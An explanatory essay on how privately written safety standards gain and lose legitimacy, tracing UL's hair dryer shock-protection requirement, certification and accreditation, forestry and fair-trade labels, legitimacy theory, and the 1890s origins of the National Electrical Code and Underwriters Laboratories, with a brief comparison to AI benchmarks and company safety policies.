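# How privately written safety standards gain and lose legitimacy, from electrical certification to AI benchmarks

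## What a private safety standard is and how it gets its force

A private standard is a written requirement or test produced by a body other than a government, such as an engineering society, a trade association, a laboratory, a campaign group or a single company. Private standards cover the plugs on household appliances, the steel in buildings, the management of forests, the terms on which importers buy coffee and, in recent years, the testing of artificial intelligence (AI) models. Nobody has to follow a private standard merely because it exists, yet some bind almost every firm in their industry. Others have lost the public's trust or come to serve the firms they cover. The question of a private body's legitimacy is whether people accept it as entitled to make rules, and whether it deserves that acceptance.

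Product standards are centuries old. Paiement's *Transnational Sustainability Laws* describes engravings of bread loaves on the thirteenth-century minster in Freiburg, Germany, that set the size of loaf bakers could sell in the market there. A special court sat under the eaves and heard shoppers' complaints. The present system, with a standards body in each country and a few international bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), dates largely from the mid-twentieth century.

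### One hair dryer, from requirement to mark

Inside most hair dryers, a fan blows air across a coil of bare, live wire. If the dryer falls into a sink or bath, current can pass through the water and through anyone who reaches for it. *Substantial Product Hazard List* (2011), from the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods in the United States, cites 110 reported deaths from this cause between 1980 and 1986. The remedy is a block-shaped plug containing a circuit interrupter, which senses stray current and cuts the power within a fraction of a second.

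The requirement to fit such protection came from Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private American organisation that writes standards and tests products against them. From October 1987, UL 859, its standard for household grooming appliances, required protection only when the dryer's switch was off. From January 1991, it also required protection when the switch was on. Between those dates, a maker could comply fully and still sell a dryer that might electrocute someone who dropped it while using it. That risk fell on users, who had not written the standard.

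Writing standards also costs money. ASTM International, a non-profit that publishes technical standards for many industries, earns about 70% of its revenue from selling them, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit in *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc.* (2026). Firms that need the standards buy them and presumably pass the cost on to their customers.

A laboratory then has to test whether a particular dryer meets the requirement. The maker gets quotes from one or more laboratories, supplies samples and documents, and pays the bill. *Frequently Asked Questions for NRTLs and NRTL Applicants* lists the conditions for recognition by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator. Laboratories must be able to do the tests, inspect later production and handle complaints, and they must be completely independent of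 manufacturers, sellers and the employers who use the equipment. OSHA's authority covers employers, so its programme applies to a dryer used in a salon but not to one used at home.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of work, defines independence narrowly, as freedom from another organisation's control. It defines impartiality separately, as objectivity about the result. A laboratory that no manufacturer controls may still want to keep a manufacturer's business. If it passes a bad design, a customer may be the first to discover the defect, by getting an electric shock, and the manufacturer may then face a recall.

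Certification is a statement by a body other than the maker that a product, site or firm meets a standard. The laboratories that OSHA recognises both test and certify products. After testing samples, they authorise the maker to put a registered mark on the product, and they return to inspect what the factory produces. A maker's own statement that its product meets a standard is a declaration. OSHA treats the European Union's CE mark as a declaration and does not accept it as a substitute for certification.

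Certifiers compete, so a maker unhappy with one certifier's price or speed can try another. Before its 2011 rule, the Commission found 16 suppliers of hair dryers in UL's directory of products that met UL 859, and another 42 in the directory of Intertek, a rival whose mark is called ETL. A certificate gives buyers less protection than they may suppose, because under the ISO/IEC definition it carries no contractual or legal guarantee of its own.

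A certifier must also be checked for competence and independence, a process called accreditation. OSHA does a version of this when it recognises a laboratory. Its staff review the application, generally visit the premises, invite public comment and then audit the laboratory regularly. Recognition must be renewed every five years, and the laboratory pays fees for much of this work.

Elsewhere, private accreditors do the checking and recognise one another's work across borders. Since 1 January 2026, a single organisation has led this arrangement in place of two older ones, according to BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*. It manages the recognition agreements, according to *Global Accreditation Cooperation*, a guide to the change from the American accreditor ANAB. A careless accreditor can cast doubt on every certificate from the bodies it approved, including the honest ones.

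All this work has little effect until someone requires products to meet the standard. In 1990, CPSC's *Some New Hair Dryers Offer Improved Electrocution Protection When Immersed In Water* advised shoppers to look for the new plug and a recognised laboratory's mark. In 2002, the Commission's staff wrote to manufacturers and importers that they considered any consumer dryer without the protection a substantial hazard. The 2011 rule put that view into law. CPSC's *Hand Supported Hair Dryers* explains that the Commission can now order a firm to repair, replace or refund an unprotected dryer, and that the authorities must turn such dryers away at the border.

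| Period | Protection under UL 859 | Reported deaths | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1986 | None | 110 | 15.7 |
| 1987–1990 | Switch off only, from October 1987 | 39 | 9.75 |
| 1991–1997 | Switch off or on | 12 | 1.71 |
| 1998–2007 | Switch off or on, with most older dryers out of use | 3 | 0.3 |

The timing fits the standard closely, but these are reported deaths without a comparison group. Shock-protected outlets were also becoming more common in American bathrooms in those decades, so the standard may not be the only cause of the decline.

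Nearly all of the fall came before the law. By the time of the rule, CPSC estimated that more than 95% of the roughly 23 million dryers sold each year already complied. Congress had designed the power to work in this order. The Commission may list a missing safety feature as a hazard only if the feature is easy to observe, a voluntary standard already covers it, that standard has reduced injuries, and most of the market complies. The rule requires makers to build in the protection that UL described, but not to obtain a certificate.

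### Standards, labels, codes, benchmarks and laws

People use these words loosely, and much of the argument over private rules turns on the differences.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Federal Participation in the Development and Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (2016), a circular addressed to US federal agencies, defines a standard broadly. The definition covers rules and characteristics for products and production methods, test methods, terminology and labelling requirements, but not codes of ethics or standards of personal conduct. The circular reserves the name "voluntary consensus standard" for standards written through a process that is open to interested parties, is balanced so that no single interest dominates, and provides due process and a route of appeal. The process must also end in general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity. Many private standards do not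 qualify. From around the 1980s, groups of firms in some industries began writing standards among themselves to avoid the slower consensus process.

A shopper sees the label, which looks much the same whether it stands for a detailed standard and yearly inspections or for very little.

A code of conduct is a set of promises about how an organisation will behave. *Literature Review on Voluntary Social and Environmental Standards and Governance* (Ha, 2012) uses a definition of voluntary codes that covers commitments by a single organisation as well as by many. A company can therefore write, interpret and amend its own code without asking anyone. AI companies' frontier safety policies began as codes of this kind. In them, a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

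A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule for comparing AI models. The score has no pass mark unless somebody sets one. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that policymakers and companies have begun to treat such tests as standards. In most technical fields, they point out, people first agree on a requirement and then design an evaluation to check it. In AI, the evaluations came first and have taken the place of the agreement. With many benchmarks available and little consensus about which one suits which purpose, a company can pick those on which its product scores well.

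Unlike all of these, a law lets the government punish people who never agreed to it. The distinction isn't sharp, though, because legislators often borrow text from private standards.

### How a voluntary text becomes hard to refuse

Private standards most commonly gain force through purchasing. A large buyer writes the standard into its contracts, and suppliers must comply or lose the sale. In their purchasing, US federal agencies must use voluntary consensus standards rather than standards written only for government, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. Regulating buyers can create the same pressure. OSHA cannot order a manufacturer to have anything certified, but it can penalise an employer whose electrical equipment lacks the approval OSHA's rules require. Employers therefore want certified equipment, which gives manufacturers good reason to supply it.

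Insurers can apply similar pressure. An insurer may have to pay when faulty equipment starts a fire, so it may charge more for a building with uncertified equipment, refuse to cover it, or make certification a term of the policy. The owner then needs the mark even if the law doesn't require it. Underwriters Laboratories is named after underwriters, the people who decide which risks an insurer will take and at what price. This pressure is limited because insurers have little reason to care about harm they will never have to pay for.

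Through incorporation by reference, a law makes a private standard binding by naming it, usually without reprinting its text. US agencies have issued thousands of such regulations, according to the Administrative Conference of the United States' *Adoption of Recommendations* (2012). A standard named in a law can also make other standards binding by naming them. Philadelphia adopted the 2018 International Building Code, a model code from a private body, as its own building code, and that model code names ASTM standards for steel and aluminium. A Philadelphia builder can therefore break the law by departing from an ASTM standard that the city's code does not mention.

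The builder also cannot always read the standard without paying, because ASTM holds the copyright. When UpCodes, a start-up, posted ten ASTM standards online for free, ASTM sued. In April 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit refused to order UpCodes to take them down while the case continues, because it thought the company was likely to win on fair use. The judges recognised that incorporating private standards into law saves public money and brings in expertise, but can also leave people answerable to rules they cannot find in the public code. If everyone can read the standards for free once a legislature adopts them, however, ASTM could lose part of the income that pays for writing them.

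When a federal agency incorporates a standard into law, it must name a specific edition, and moving to a newer one can require a full rulemaking with public comment. This leaves some laws out of date, and ASTM had already updated nine of the ten standards in the UpCodes case. But the requirement also stops a private committee from changing federal law by voting to revise a standard.

Courts can give a standard force after an injury, even where no statute mentions it. Negligence depends on whether the defendant took reasonable care. As evidence, an injured customer can cite a well-known standard that the maker ignored, and a maker can cite one that it followed. In American law, following a standard does not by itself prove reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tug owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive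 weather warnings, although most tug owners did not supply radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

### Why governments leave the writing to others

Governments usually use private standards because of expertise and cost. Most of the engineers who know how circuit interrupters fail work for the firms that make or test them. To write its own standards, a government would have to hire or train such people for thousands of products. The federal circuit gives both reasons, saying that agencies save the expense of developing standards and can rely on private expertise.

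Speed is a third reason, though it has more exceptions. The hair dryer rule drew only six public comments, all broadly in favour, and still took more than thirteen months from proposal to final text. Private bodies can be slow too. UL took over three years to extend its protection requirement from dryers that were switched off to those that were switched on, and every objector has a chance to delay a process that requires general agreement.

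A persistent worry is that the people who know most about a product also tend to have the most at stake in the rule. In 2007 three suppliers accounted for about 92% of American hair dryer sales. Firms in that position could want a weak requirement because it costs less, or a demanding one that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. Abdu and Jacobs cite research on the use of complex standards to keep competitors out, and of funding and committee seats to steer the evidence. Influence that pulls a standard away from its stated purpose and towards the interests of the firms it should restrain is usually called capture.

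The circular's balance requirement is a partial answer. Under it, agencies should also consider whether fees and ways of taking part keep out small firms and public interest groups. This is sensible because an open meeting does little for a group that cannot afford to send anyone.

### Why forests and coffee belong in the comparison

Forestry and fair-trade labels concern how people made a product, not whether it is safe to use. They cover matters such as whether loggers spared a forest or what a farmer received for a sack of coffee. Unlike the older technical bodies, the organizations that govern these labels often admit campaigners and unions as well as companies. Governments that join have no special authority.

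Sustainability labels, like electrical certification, serve buyers who depend on someone else's word, and here the dependence is greater. A shopper can see the block-shaped plug on a hair dryer and press its test button, but can't tell by looking at a plank whether its forest was carefully managed or ruined, or by tasting coffee what the grower earned. By 2017 an index that Paiement consulted listed 458 ecolabels. Paiement writes that the bodies behind such labels can be seen either as a new kind of regulator serving public values or as a business arrangement for shared marketing. Treating them as regulators may lend respectability to greenwashing (environmental claims without much substance) and delay proper regulation, while treating them as marketing arrangements may lead people to overlook their real power over how firms behave.

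Arguments about who should be in charge of these schemes are also unusually well documented. The Forest Stewardship Council was the first scheme to set standards for forest management and to certify and label the results. Many scholars in Ha's review say campaigners and companies built it because governments at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio failed to agree on an enforceable convention. The sociologist Tim Bartley objects that this account is incomplete, because governments helped to build certification and the schemes came out of conflict and bargaining as well as a gap in the law.

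A few dozen California farmers formed an association in 1973 and had published standards for organic farming by the following year. In 2000 the US Department of Agriculture issued a single national set. Some critics think the move to central rules made the requirements less strict and gave industrial farms the leading role.

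## What it means for a private standard to be legitimate

The California farmers who wrote their own organic standards in the 1970s had no law to enforce them, so they depended on other people's willingness to accept the standards.

A body is legitimate in the descriptive sense when people widely believe it has the right to make rules, and in the normative sense when it actually has that right. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) points out that disputes over the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers trade rules between countries, are typically about the normative sense. A critic may know that most governments accept the WTO and still deny that it has any right to make rules.

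Believing that a body has the right to make rules is different from liking the rules. A chess club member who agreed to the club's rules has a reason to follow even one she thinks is silly. Buchanan and Keohane call this a content-independent reason, because it doesn't depend on that rule's merits. Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, concludes that firms and campaign groups aren't being governed in any meaningful sense if they reconsider their support at every decision.

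### Adoption, legal force and results

A standard can spread without anyone accepting its author's right to set it. Suppose a frozen-food company buys nearly the whole catch of one port and turns away any boat that breaks its rules on nets. Every boat will follow the rules, but the crews may still think the company has no right to tell them how to fish. They might quickly drop the rules if another buyer arrived.

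A buyer's power can even make others less willing to accept a standard. Unilever, the consumer-goods company, dominated the development of the Marine Stewardship Council, which runs a label for sustainable fisheries. In *Can Non-State Global Governance Be Legitimate?* (2007), the political scientists Steven Bernstein and Benjamin Cashore give this as one reason why few environmental and social groups supported the scheme. The council later overhauled its governance after complaints of a "democratic deficit".

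Legal force is also a separate matter. Philadelphia's building code binds builders to ASTM standards that many of them never chose and may not have read. Conversely, nearly all American hair dryers had shock protection before any federal rule required it. Bernstein and Hannah (2008), in *Non-State Global Standard Setting and the WTO*, describe certification schemes that are formally voluntary, although a firm may join because it fears a consumer boycott. They also ask when trade law would recognise such a scheme's rules as an international standard. A scheme could gain that recognition with little support from the growers or loggers who have to follow it. Schouten and Glasbergen (2011), in *Creating legitimacy in global private governance*, treat legality, moral justification and acceptance separately in their study of a palm oil scheme.

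A trusted label may also do little to change companies' practices. Collins Pine, a timber company in Oregon, was among the first to support the Forest Stewardship Council, because it wanted to distinguish itself from heavily criticised competitors. Bernstein and Cashore argue that firms like this join first because they already come close to meeting the requirements, so early certification has a limited effect on how forests are managed. A shopper could correctly infer from the label that such a firm's forest was well managed, even though certification had not caused the good management.

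### Self-interest, approval and habit

*Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) distinguishes three kinds of legitimacy, based on why people accept an organisation. An organisation has pragmatic legitimacy when people accept it out of self-interest, and moral legitimacy when they judge that it is doing the right thing. It has cognitive legitimacy when they find it so easy to understand, or take it so much for granted, that they don't consider an alternative.

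All three can support the same mark. A hair dryer maker might accept UL's right to set requirements because shops won't stock a dryer without a recognised mark. An engineer might accept it because she thinks UL tests carefully. A shopper might look for the mark out of habit, without ever wondering who awards it.

Some of these reasons last longer than others. The maker's support could end when the shops change their policy. The engineer's support should survive that change, but not a scandal over faked tests. The shopper's acceptance may outlast both, which helps UL but isn't much evidence that UL deserves it.

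A scheme can also lose one audience by satisfying another. If an industry's own scheme is cheap to join and lenient with offenders, members have good reason to like it, but outsiders have good reason to dislike it. Bowen (2019) identifies such tensions between pragmatic and moral legitimacy, and finds that research on industry self-regulation has neglected them. Approval also does not always lead to action. A shopper can approve of a label and still buy a cheaper product without it. *From Judgment to Action* (2026) observes that research has mostly assumed that people support whatever they judge to be appropriate.

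### Authority without a state

Cashore used Suchman's ideas to explain how certification schemes with no government behind them could get companies to obey. In *Legitimacy and the Privatization of Environmental Governance* (2002), he called these schemes "non-state market-driven" governance systems. Levin, Cashore and Koppell (2009), in *Can Non-State Certification Systems Bolster State-Centered Efforts to Promote Sustainable Development*, set out five features that distinguish them:

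- No government uses its authority to make firms follow the rules.
- Standing procedures let a wide range of groups take part and revise the rules over time.
- The rules deal with environmental or social problems.
- Support comes from producers and buyers along the supply chain, who weigh the costs and benefits of joining.
- Someone verifies that members comply.

The third feature raises the question of why firms join. Firms gain from following many technical standards, such as a common plug or a shared accounting method, but a rule against clearing forest or underpaying growers usually costs them money. To make joining worthwhile, a scheme needs retailers who insist on the label, customers who pay extra for it, or campaigners who embarrass firms that refuse.

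Campaigners have a different reason to take part. They want less damage to forests or better pay for growers, and they will judge the scheme by whether it delivers. Firms also need their approval, since a label that every environmental group denounces won't protect anyone from a boycott. Schleifer (2015), in *Creating Legitimacy for Private Rules*, says Cashore and his co-authors treat legitimacy as a resource that a scheme's managers have to look after. In practice, managers have to keep the support of both firms and campaigners, although what pleases one group often annoys the other.

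### From a few willing firms to settled authority

Bernstein and Cashore divide the growth of such a scheme into three phases. In the first phase, initiation, there is little demand for certified goods, and the firms that join are mostly those that can do so cheaply. Some already meet the requirements, while others have owners who care about the cause and no shareholders pressing for quick profits. Early supporters of fair-trade coffee, for example, tended to be small cafés with educated customers who liked to hear where their coffee came from. Firms and campaigners get on well at this stage, but the scheme covers too little of the market to solve the problem that prompted it.

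The second phase, building support, is much harder. Most firms have stayed out because complying would cost them more, and unless buyers start paying extra, the obvious way to attract them is to relax the requirements. But campaigners have seen the first members meet the rules, so they treat those rules as a minimum and press for stricter ones. The first members may not be eager to admit others either, if they earn money from a label that sets them apart.

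Firms that object to the original scheme often start their own, with easier rules and less outside participation. Bernstein and Cashore found that these rivals sometimes become stricter as they compete for credibility. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, began to require outside verification in 2005. The Fair Labor Association, which covers clothing factories, had no independent checks at first but introduced compulsory audits in response to a competitor. Supporters of rival schemes can also learn how the industry works by arguing with each other. But the two sides may go back and forth for years, or governments may step in and regulate.

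In the third phase, political legitimacy, firms and campaigners still fight, but they fight over the rules from within the scheme and don't threaten to leave over each decision. Because nearly every firm in the legitimate market now belongs, the scheme can raise its requirements without putting members at a disadvantage.

No scheme had fully reached this phase when Bernstein and Cashore wrote. They built their theory from more than 230 interviews and 21 country studies, mostly about forestry, but didn't test it. Their account of the last step comes from other research on how opponents learn to work together. They also doubt that such authority ever becomes fully automatic, because people keep asking for reasons and someone has to supply them.

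A scheme can have a narrower aim. The Gold Standard, which Levin and colleagues studied, certified carbon-cutting projects that already qualified under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. It checked for environmental and social benefits that the treaty's own procedures tended to neglect. Because governments had already created the market, the Gold Standard could add a requirement without winning over a whole industry. Levin and colleagues therefore argue that such a scheme gains legitimacy differently.

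### Which standards deserve support

None of this shows whether people are right to accept a standard, because a skilful public relations department might get a bad scheme through all three phases.

Reglitz (2015), in *Political legitimacy without a claim*, separates the question of whether an authority may make rules at all from the question of whether those under it have decisive moral reasons to comply. For private standards the first question is usually easy, since anyone may write and publish a requirement. It is harder to say why anyone else should follow it, and whether buyers, insurers or governments may make refusal expensive.

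Buchanan and Keohane propose three main tests of legitimacy. An institution must not persist in serious injustice, by which they mainly mean violating basic human rights. It must provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide significantly better. And its conduct must broadly match its stated procedures and goals. They treat these as strong presumptions, so an institution that fails one might still deserve support if the alternatives were bad enough. They don't require an institution to be fully just, because people disagree too much about justice and because waiting for a perfect institution would mean going without useful ones.

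Outsiders often can't tell whether an institution passes these tests. Buchanan and Keohane suggest looking at how it handles information. They compare the outsider to a used-car buyer, who can reasonably assume the worst if the seller won't let a mechanic inspect the car. They also warn that accountability does little good if the institution answers to the wrong people. The World Bank has long been highly accountable, but to its largest donors. Similarly, a certifier might answer scrupulously to the companies that pay it and to nobody else.

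Buchanan and Keohane write about bodies that governments create, such as the WTO and the International Monetary Fund, and also expect these bodies to have the continuing consent of democratic states. Most private standards bodies have no such consent, so their defenders have to rely more on the freedom to refuse the standard, the chance to take part in writing it, or the good it does.

### A fair say and a good outcome

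Political scientists distinguish "input" legitimacy, which comes from how a body makes its decisions, from "output" legitimacy, which comes from how well the decisions work. Schleifer adds fair procedure, including a way to settle complaints. Some schemes, such as the Forest Stewardship Council, try for all three. The council gives environmental, social and economic members equal voting weight, consults independent scientists and has a formal disputes process. The Marine Stewardship Council's founders put more emphasis on expertise, partly to make up for giving outsiders less of a role.

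Many schemes offer less than their language suggests. Schleifer cites a study of 426 voluntary sustainability standards in which only 30 had clear procedures for settling disputes. Another study found that 22 self-described "multi-stakeholder" schemes varied widely in how many interests they included.

Broad participation is also neither necessary nor sufficient for good results. The people who used hair dryers did not write UL's requirement for shock protection, yet reported deaths fell steeply after UL introduced it. It would be odd to call the requirement worthless because the people it saved had not been consulted. A scheme could also include every interested group and still produce a rule with so many exceptions that it changes nothing. The need for agreement makes this more likely, since each group can hold out for its own exception.

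Audiences differ in which of the two they care about. Bernstein notes that private environmental and social schemes face stricter demands for democratic procedure than comparable government-run bodies. One likely reason is that a government can rely on its general authority when someone challenges a decision. A label's managers can't, so people ask them to show who took part in the decision.

### "Nobody asked us"

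Take a coffee grower whose only buyer has begun to require a certificate, under rules that a committee in another country wrote. Her objection can be set out in steps:

1. The standard binds her, because in practice she can't refuse it.
2. Nobody has the right to bind people who had no say in the rules.
3. She had no say.
4. So the committee has no right to bind her.

Her consent is a poor defence of the standard because she has nowhere else to sell, even though nobody forced her to sign the contract. It would be a good defence if she were a café owner who had chosen one label out of several. Buchanan and Keohane make the same point about weak countries and the WTO: consent confers legitimacy only if it is substantially voluntary, and staying out would harm such countries too much. Her consent also doesn't cover the pickers she hires or the neighbours downstream, who signed nothing.

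Another reply is that some questions belong to experts, such as how much current will stop a heart, which a vote would probably get wrong. But standards also involve judgements about cost and risk. When UL at first required protection only for dryers that were switched off, an engineer could have explained what would happen if someone dropped one that was running. Engineering couldn't settle whether it was fair to accept three more years of that risk to give manufacturers time to adapt. On such questions, the people bearing the risk have as good a claim to be heard as the experts, many of whom work for the manufacturers.

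The strongest reply appeals to results. If the rules leave the grower and her neighbours better off than any realistic alternative would, that is a strong reason to support the rules, even though she had no part in writing them. Buchanan and Keohane think the case for global institutions rests mainly on such benefits, and they don't require everyone affected to take part in judging an institution's policies. That requirement would also make much ordinary law illegitimate, since a country's tariffs can ruin foreign farmers who have no vote in it.

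But somebody has to establish that the results are good, and that they are good for the grower. The evidence is often open to dispute. Grabs, Auld and Cashore observe in *Private regulation, public policy, and the perils of adverse ontological selection* that scholars looking at the same evidence disagree widely about which problems private rules can solve. If only the committee measures its success, the grower has to rely on the committee's own account.

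Requiring a say in advance is therefore too demanding, but none of the three replies defeats a more modest requirement. People who can't avoid a standard should be able to find out how it affects them, object to it, and get a reasoned answer from someone with the power to change it. A grower who can do none of these things has a fair complaint even if the rules are good.

### Six questions for any private standard

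- Who wrote it? The membership list matters less than who turned up, who paid their fares and who held the votes. A seat for "civil society" may go to a campaign group with aims of its own, which the people it claims to represent may not share.
- Who could object? A right to comment is worth little if the draft is available only in English, or if the committee need not reply.
- Who pays? Money may come from selling the standard, from members' fees or from the firms under inspection, and each source gives somebody a reason to be displeased with a strict result.
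- Who checks? A maker's own word, a certifier's visit and an accreditor's audit of the certifier offer different degrees of assurance. It also matters whether the checker can look at anything it likes or only at what the firm chooses to show.
- Who can leave, and at what cost? If a large firm can switch to an easier scheme whenever it likes while a small supplier has no choice, the scheme will tend to bend towards the large firm.
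- How does failure become visible? A faulty hair dryer may leave a body and a report to the authorities. Damage to a distant forest may leave neither, unless somebody outside the scheme has the access, the money and the motive to go and look.

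## How electrical safety certification became authoritative

American fire insurers were writing rules for electric wiring by the early 1880s, because they paid for the damage when bad wiring burned down a building. The National Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of insurers, adopted the New York insurers' rules in 1882, according to Mike Holt Enterprises' *NEC History and Purpose*, and Boston's insurers issued a similar set a month later. An owner who ignored such rules could find it hard to insure the building. Companies that made electrical equipment or sold electricity therefore had to satisfy the insurers' rules, and by 1890 they wanted to help write them.

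### The bureau that never met again

In February 1890 the National Electric Light Association, which represented power companies, appointed a committee to agree a single set of rules with the insurers. The two sides met that August in Cape May, New Jersey. Fourteen insurance organisations, representing a hundred or more companies, sent delegates, as did leading electrical manufacturers, including Edison and Westinghouse. They set up a joint body, the National Electric Insurance Bureau, and asked a subcommittee to compile a code from rules already in use.

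The subcommittee finished its code in 1891, and insurers' associations across the country adopted it. But the bureau's president never called another meeting. The insurers kept changing the rules without the electrical companies, which had helped agree on the first text but had no way to take part in revising it. In 1893 C. M. Goddard, of an insurers' exchange in New England, brought together insurance inspectors from the United States and Canada, and they formed their own electrical committee.

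Most of this account comes from William Brophy, who spoke for the power companies at a conference in New York in March 1896. Brophy had a grievance, but William McDevitt of the Philadelphia fire underwriters confirms his story in the minutes of the National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules, and adds that the bureau's president was an insurer. McDevitt had suggested inviting the lighting companies to the inspectors' first meeting, but some of his colleagues had opposed it.

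### Who sat in the room in 1896

By the end of 1895, the United States had five standards for the safe use of electrical equipment, according to Fire & Safety Journal Americas' *Growth, challenges, and milestones*. New York City alone had five bureaus judging electrical work. C. H. Wilmerding, the president of the power companies' association, complained that his members often had to throw out large stocks of material because it no longer met the rules. He wanted a standing committee that could revise one national code, so that companies would know what to buy.

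The minutes list 22 men from fire insurance, power companies, street railways, the telegraph and telephone companies, General Electric, Westinghouse, the architects' and engineers' societies, the fire service and the city of Pittsburgh. Nobody represented tenants or householders, although the architect Alfred Stone spoke up for clients who could not afford to wire their buildings.

Stone also asked whether manufacturers should belong to a body that would judge their products. He thought the "moral force" of its decisions would depend on whom it represented. A committee then proposed letting manufacturers attend and speak but not vote on the rules. According to Stone, S. Dana Greene of General Electric, who represented manufacturers on the committee, argued for this as strongly as anyone. Greene may have seen that insurers would trust the rules more if his company had not voted on them. Charles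 Scott of Westinghouse gave another reason for large manufacturers to welcome strict rules, saying they would protect makers of good equipment from cheap and inferior competition.

Under the proposal, some commercial interests would still vote. Power companies and street railways would keep their votes because they belonged to national associations, although the chairman thought the Postal Telegraph Company, which manufactured nothing, would be excluded because it was a business. The conference chose a committee of seven to draft the code. Insurers were the largest group but not a majority, with three seats, and the power companies, street railways, architects and electrical engineers had one each.

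The power companies were sometimes stricter than the insurers. A wire heats up as it carries more current, so every code limited the current for each thickness of wire. For one thick wire, the power companies' code allowed 175 amperes and the National Board's allowed 218. The Factory Mutuals, a separate group of insurers, kept to the lower figure. Their inspector, E. V. French, had run a current only 20 amperes above the National Board's limit through a slightly thinner wire, and its insulation began to soften in about ten minutes. Boston's Edison company had also argued for thick wires, because customers kept adding lamps and then blamed the company for poor service.

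The delegates also argued about cost. Francis Jones of the Postal Telegraph Company warned that expensive requirements could stifle the business, as he believed they had in London, and leave the insurers with no premiums to collect. Stone complained that the rules on the pipes that carry wires through buildings tied architects to two or three patented products. Most speakers thought plain iron pipe was good enough. William Merrill, the National Board's delegate, replied that stray current reaching metalwork caused more burn-outs in the insurers' records than anything else. Francis Crocker, for the electrical engineers, said that only long experience could settle the matter. Pipe was still contentious in 1980, when steel producers packed a meeting to keep plastic pipe out of the same code.

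The National Board's rules included a list of acceptable wires by brand, and Stone moved to delete it because it amounted to a guarantee for those makers. Merrill explained that inspectors used such lists because an inspector in a small town could read that insulation must withstand two weeks in water but could not test the wire in front of him. The delegates voted to delete the brands anyway. That was sensible for a code, but inspectors still needed someone to tell them which wire to accept.

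### From a recommendation to building law

The drafting committee sent its text to 1,200 people in the United States and Europe for comment, according to Electrical Contractor's *125 and Counting*. The insurers of the National Board of Fire Underwriters published the resulting *National Electrical Code* of 1897 as their own rules. PASS reports in a short history of electrical standards that the code replaced the insurers' earlier rules.

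The conference delegates had voted unanimously to recommend the code to the associations that sent them. *1897 NEC first 58 pages long*, a transcript of the code's opening pages, lists nine associations: three insurance bodies, the power companies, the street railways, the fire engineers, the architects and two engineering societies. No manufacturer is among them. Not all of the associations had voted when the code came out, and the publisher promised to record each decision as it came. The code therefore had broad support from the start, but most of its immediate force came from the insurers.

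Insurers could get a code adopted more easily than they could get people to follow it. Merrill told the 1896 conference that nearly all the country's cities and insurance organisations, except in New York City, had adopted the National Board's earlier rules, but that people in many parts of the country were breaking every clause daily. He described a workman who had run a bare wire from a tram line into a building to power a motor and told the occupant that a covered wire would not work.

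An insurer can act against bad wiring only if it finds out about it. Brophy, who also worked for Boston's wire department, said established firms there gave him little trouble, and the danger came from unqualified men who undercut them and hid their work from both the insurers and the city. Morris Mead, of Pittsburgh's electricity bureau, thought cities should put the rules into ordinances, as Pittsburgh had done. Unlike an insurer, a city could enforce the rules on uninsured owners. Massachusetts already required each of its cities to appoint an inspector of wires.

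In 1911 the code passed to the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which fire insurers had created but which had admitted other members since 1904. NFPA reports that all 50 states have now adopted the code. It is a model code, like the building code that Philadelphia adopted, and NFPA revises it every three years, according to IEEE's *National electric code*.

### A laboratory above a fire station

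By then, Merrill had found a way to fill the gap the delegates left. He had studied electrical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and become an inspector for Boston's fire insurers. He urged them to test electrical equipment before it went on sale, but they turned him down. His chance came with the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago, where miles of wiring ran close to walls of plaster and jute. Insurers considered refusing to cover the fairgrounds, and Chicago's insurers brought Merrill in to inspect the wiring.

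Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016), the organisation's authorised history, credits Merrill's inspections with helping to persuade the insurers to issue policies. The organisation's president wrote the foreword, and the text praises the mark's "incorruptible credibility". The book is useful for learning what Merrill's laboratory did, but it is weak evidence of how much good the laboratory did. For example, its counts of tests and labels show how widely the mark was used but don't measure how many fires it prevented.

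UL Standards & Engagement, the non-profit that now publishes UL's standards, says the laboratory's first funding came from two groups of insurers, the Chicago Underwriters Association and the Western Insurance Union. According to the authorised history, some electrical manufacturers also backed the laboratory, so it had ties from the beginning to the industry whose products it tested. Merrill set it up in a room above a fire insurance patrol station. Wernick's *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*, a short company history, puts the cost of his measuring equipment and furniture at $350.

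The laboratory issued its first report on 24 March 1894. A manufacturer claimed that its asbestos paper, sold as insulation, would neither burn nor absorb water. The laboratory found that the paper did not burn but did absorb water, a fault that a buyer's match test would have missed and that made the paper unsuitable as electrical insulation.

At the 1896 conference, H. C. Wirt of General Electric admitted that he had tested a switch sold for ten amperes and found it unsafe above two. Brophy said he could not buy fuses that came close to their marked ratings. In 1898, after about a thousand tests, the laboratory published its first list of approved fittings and devices, which gave inspectors help that the code no longer provided. The National Board became the laboratory's sponsor, and in 1901 the laboratory obtained a charter from Illinois as Underwriters Laboratories. The charter allowed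 it to contract with manufacturers to test their products and recommend them to insurers.

### How the mark spread

A test of one sample is weak evidence about the next ten thousand items from the same factory. From about 1905, UL dealt with this by inspecting factories and attaching labels to goods that matched the tested sample. *Fire Protection History-Part 91* (Schulte, 2012) reprints a 1914 speech in which Merrill described the system. UL's inspectors were then examining products at about 1,000 factories, and makers had used some 40 million labels the year before, up from a few thousand in the system's first year. In some industries, UL also collected products after months or years of use, retested them and recorded their defects.

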